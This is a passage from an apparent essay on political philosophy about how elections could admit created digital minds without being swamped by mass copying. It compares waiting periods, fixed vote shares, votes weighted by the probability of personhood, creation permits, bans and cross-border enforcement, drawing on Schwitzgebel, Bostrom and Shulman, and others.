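If the wait and the cap were combined, a founder could award a place only to a mind that had already run for seven years. The founder could judge the mind on its record, and nobody could make loyal voters just before an election. This would protect the founders well, but it would eventually leave nearly everyone else without a place after their wait. When the created population reaches 12.8 billion, 100 million minds have waited long enough, and there is a place for each. Seven years later, 12.8 billion have waited long enough, and 127 out of every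 128 get no place.

The independence test works better when combined with a fixed share. In the scenario, 5.12 billion independent minds pass the test and split half the vote, so each has about 1/51 of a founder's vote. The test keeps the company's minds from taking over the created minds' half, and the fixed share keeps the independent minds from outvoting the founders.

The fixed share also limits the damage from testing errors, which would probably occur in practice. Suppose examiners wrongly pass 5% of the company's minds, and the company responds by making a hundred times as many. The loyal minds that wrongly passed would have 88% of the vote under the test alone, but 44% if the fixed share also applied. The company would then still need about 12% of the founders to vote with it.

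This combination comes closer to meeting both standards than any other rule in the table. It would still leave 7.68 billion of the company's minds without a vote until somebody freed them or they changed. The votes of those that passed would also keep shrinking. After another seven years of doubling, each would have about 1/6,550 of a founder's vote.

### Votes weighted by the probability of personhood

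Another proposal would reduce the weight of a vote when it is uncertain whether the voter deserves full rights. Schwitzgebel imagines an AI system called Billy that has a 15% chance of deserving the full rights of a person. Billy would get 15% of any right that can be divided. A rescue worker might save seven systems like him over one human, but would save the human over six. Someone who assaulted him might get 15% of the usual penalty, he might pay an 85% tax on his income, and his vote would count for 15% of an ordinary citizen's. Rights that are hard to divide, such as the right to reproduce, might go to some systems like him by lottery.

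Schwitzgebel objects that large numbers of such systems could still sway elections. In the scenario above, 12.8 billion Billies would have the equivalent of 1.92 billion full votes, or 95% of the total. If their number doubles every year, counting each Billy as 15% of a vote delays the point at which they match the founders' voting power by only about 2.7 years. Officials could keep the founders at half the vote only by putting the chance that Billy is a person at 0.8% and then halving it every year, regardless of the evidence.

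If the Billies are persons, they would be seriously oppressed, with less political voice, property and legal protection than they deserve. Systems with the same design are probably either all persons or all not, so the weighting would be wrong in either case. If the Billies are not persons, 1.92 billion votes would represent nobody, and if they are, 12.8 billion persons would each be missing 85% of a vote.

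Schwitzgebel also expects people to disagree about the probability, and nobody could justify a precise figure. A party that expected to win the Billies' votes might argue for 40%, and its rival for 5%.

Scaling down other rights could create loopholes. Suppose the usual penalty for fraud is six times the money taken. At 15% of that, somebody who cheated Billy out of $1,000 would pay $900 and keep $100, even if the police always caught him.

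Howells-Whitaker and Lazar object to the related idea of giving persons more or less standing according to how sentient they are. They call the result a caste system, and point out that a human who felt pleasure and pain only faintly would also count for less. They prefer Rawls's view that anyone who has the moral capacities to a minimum degree is a full equal, just as a point near the edge of a circle is inside it as much as a point at the centre.

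Weighting by probability reflects uncertainty about whether Billy is a person, not a judgment that he is worth 15% of one. That makes it less insulting in theory, but his rights would be reduced just as much in practice. The weighting is most defensible as a temporary measure while the evidence improves, and even then it would need a separate limit on how many minds can be created.

### Bonds, permits and bans

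Keeping votes from shrinking requires a limit on the number of created minds. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *robot rights rule* (2015) quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who asked which right society should take from a sentient machine: "the fundamental right to copy, or the deep, democratic right to participate?"

Bostrom and Shulman would regulate copying for reasons beyond elections. Firms and states that make minds for profit or power may lack the sympathy that parents have for their children, so the law should prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be good enough.

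Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the state could require prospective creators to post a bond large enough to meet the needs of the minds they make, or could issue a fixed number of permits. A bond would protect created minds from destitution, but it would do little to protect elections, because rich creators could afford it and it would get cheaper as running costs fell.

A quota of permits works much better. Suppose the law allows a million new minds a year, in a country that starts with 100 million founders and a million created minds, and each mind gets a full vote after seven years. After fifty years there are 51 million created minds, and only 14% of them are still waiting. If the founding electorate stays the same size, created voters take 106 years to match it. So the same waiting period that fails when the population doubles every year meets both standards when creation is slow and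 steady, and nobody has to accept a fraction of a vote.

The state would still have to decide who gets the permits. If it auctioned them, one company could buy the whole quota and add a million loyal voters every year. If it gave every citizen an equal chance, many recipients would sell their permits, as founders might sell their places under a creator cap. If ministers chose the recipients, the governing party could pick creators who shared its politics. A quota would probably also need a limit for each creator and a check on who really controlled the permits.

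The strictest policy is to create no minds that could claim a vote. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds* quotes a principle from the institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration that AI systems "should not be designed such that they deserve personhood". Schwitzgebel advises against creating even beings whose personhood is debatable unless it is truly necessary.

Developers might find such a policy hard to follow, since no accepted test shows which designs deserve personhood. On Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's view, a mind without feelings might still be a person, but developers could avoid building in the moral capacities that make it one.

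Shulman and Bostrom note that a complete ban on creating new minds would be an immense loss on many views that value creating good new lives. A quota is a compromise, since it allows some new minds now and lets later generations raise the number.

### Making voters as slowly as people raise children

Schwitzgebel's Policy of Humanlike Design would limit growth by making it as slow and costly for AI persons to have children as it is for humans. Schwitzgebel argues that these AI persons would then fit into existing institutions without new voting rules. He concedes that they might find the restrictions unnecessary.

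If AI families doubled in number every thirty years, which would be fast for humans, the original million would take about 200 years to match the 100 million founders. With a voting age of eighteen, about a third of the created minds would be too young to vote at any time. Both figures would be familiar from human societies, and the founders' descendants would have generations to adapt.

The policy would be hard to maintain, however, because copying is one of the main reasons to build digital minds. A company that needs a thousand engineers would much rather copy one than raise a thousand from infancy. The policy would also do nothing about adult minds that already existed and could copy themselves.

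A participant in an online discussion of copied minds proposed a narrower rule that limits only the creation of voters. Copies would share their original's vote. Any other way of making a voter would have to be about as slow, expensive and unpredictable as raising a human child to eighteen. People could still make minds quickly and cheaply, but those minds would not add any votes.

All three conditions matter. In the earlier tax example, the rich man trails by 400,000 votes, so just over 400,000 copies would be enough to win. Suppose he has to raise children instead, at $300,000 each, and 85% of them end up agreeing with him. Each child then narrows the gap by 0.7 votes on average, since 15% vote against him. He needs about 571,000 children, at a cost of $171 billion, and has to wait eighteen years for them to grow up. If each child were equally likely to vote either way, no number of children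 would reliably help him.

A law could easily set a minimum time. Setting a minimum cost is harder, because creation gets cheaper as technology improves, and a fee that made up the difference would amount to selling votes. Requiring unpredictability is harder still, since officials would need to judge how well a designer could predict the minds' opinions, and such judgements have the same weaknesses as other independence tests. The proposal also limits the number of voters but not the number of minds. If copies kept multiplying, each copy's share of a vote would shrink towards zero, as it would under a fixed share.

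Little published work addresses how far the law could restrict AI persons' reproduction. Schwitzgebel cites an unpublished manuscript by Roelofs on limiting their reproductive rights and his own unpublished reply.

### Reproductive liberty

The obvious objection to limiting creation is that people have a right to decide whether to have children. Governments have enforced limits on family size with forced abortions and sterilisations, and nobody should want to repeat that with a new kind of person.

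Much of the horror of those policies comes from what they did to women's bodies. A limit on copying need not do anything similar, since it only stops a mind from starting another one. But AI persons might want children as much as humans do, and bodily integrity isn't the only reason people value the freedom to have them. A quota that gave couples like Shriya and Alaleh a fair chance of raising a child would be much easier to defend than one that reserved every permit for companies.

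Companies are also the easiest creators to restrict, because a firm that makes a million workers isn't exercising reproductive liberty. Bostrom and Shulman think reproductive freedom will have to adapt to beings with superhuman powers of reproduction, much as campaign finance laws limit what billionaires and corporations may spend on political speech. By that comparison, the law could restrict mass creation strictly while being lenient with families.

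In *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, Chomanski (2023) opposes most criminal bans on creating artificial persons designed to serve, even if creating them is wrong. He imagines a professor who manipulates a trusting student into an academic career, and parents who conceive a son to work on their farm and raise him to be obedient. He argues that they all act badly, but that locking them up for it would be equally excessive whether a neighbour or the state did it. He makes a possible exception for minds built to be extremely servile.

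His cases concern wrongs to the person who is shaped, whereas swamping also affects everyone else in the electorate. A closer comparison would be a professor who manipulated a million students before an election, and it seems much less excessive for the state to stop him. The state could also rely mainly on permits and refuse to register minds made without them. Chomanski would answer that a permit rule still rests on force, since the state must eventually punish people who ignore it. That is true, but laws against stuffing ballot boxes also rest on force.

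He also doubts that lawmakers could draw the line between acceptable and extreme servility, and would let different communities draw it differently. A limit of a million minds a year is arbitrary too, but officials can check compliance by counting the minds created. Letting each community set its own limit would work badly, because creators could move to wherever the limit was highest.

### Enforcement across borders

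An unregistered mind can't vote, so a country can protect its elections from secretly created minds fairly easily by asking for a permit number when a mind joins the roll. Minds made legally abroad would need to become citizens first. But a limit on creation is also meant to prevent a huge population of voteless minds, and to do that the state has to find minds that never try to register.

Bostrom and Shulman conclude that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house digital minds, including privately owned computers. To preserve privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that would have full access to a computer, report only whether it had found a crime, and then discard its memory of everything else. Its source code could be public, so anyone could check how it worked. They warn that encryption might make some things easier to hide.

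No country could enforce a worldwide limit alone. Bostrom and Shulman expect that organisations of minds that share a single goal could spread across several countries and survive action by any one government. A state that limited creation might also become poorer, and eventually militarily weaker, than rivals that didn't. Its founders would still control their own elections but have less influence over the world.

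Governments would therefore need a treaty, and some way to trust that others were keeping it. Bostrom and Shulman propose "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement. Two governments could build one together, provided each could detect any hidden loyalty the other had put in. If one government was less skilled, it could design the system itself and let the more skilled one inspect it. But that works only if the less skilled government can build a system capable of enforcing the treaty.

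### Minds created illegally

Some creators will break whatever limit is set. If the minds they make are persons, deleting them would be killing, and denying them the vote for life would punish them for their creators' crime.

The state could admit illegally created minds to the vote gradually by counting them against future permits. Suppose a company illegally makes ten million minds in a country with a quota of one million a year. If the state stopped issuing new permits for ten years and admitted a million of the illegal minds each year instead, each mind would have a date when it could start voting, and the electorate would grow no faster than before. The company should lose all control over the minds, and they might have to pass an independence test, because otherwise the company would still get the votes it wanted, only later.

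This would be unfair to couples who had obeyed the law and would now have to wait ten years for a child. The state could shorten their delay by issuing some permits anyway, but then the illegal minds would wait longer. It could also keep those minds switched off until their turn came, so they would experience no delay. But they might object to losing ten years with their friends, and few people would accept the same treatment for humans born in breach of a family-size law.

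Counting illegally created minds against the quota works only if enforcement stops most illegal creation. At a quota of a million a year, ten million minds would take ten years to admit, but 12.8 billion would take 12,800 years.
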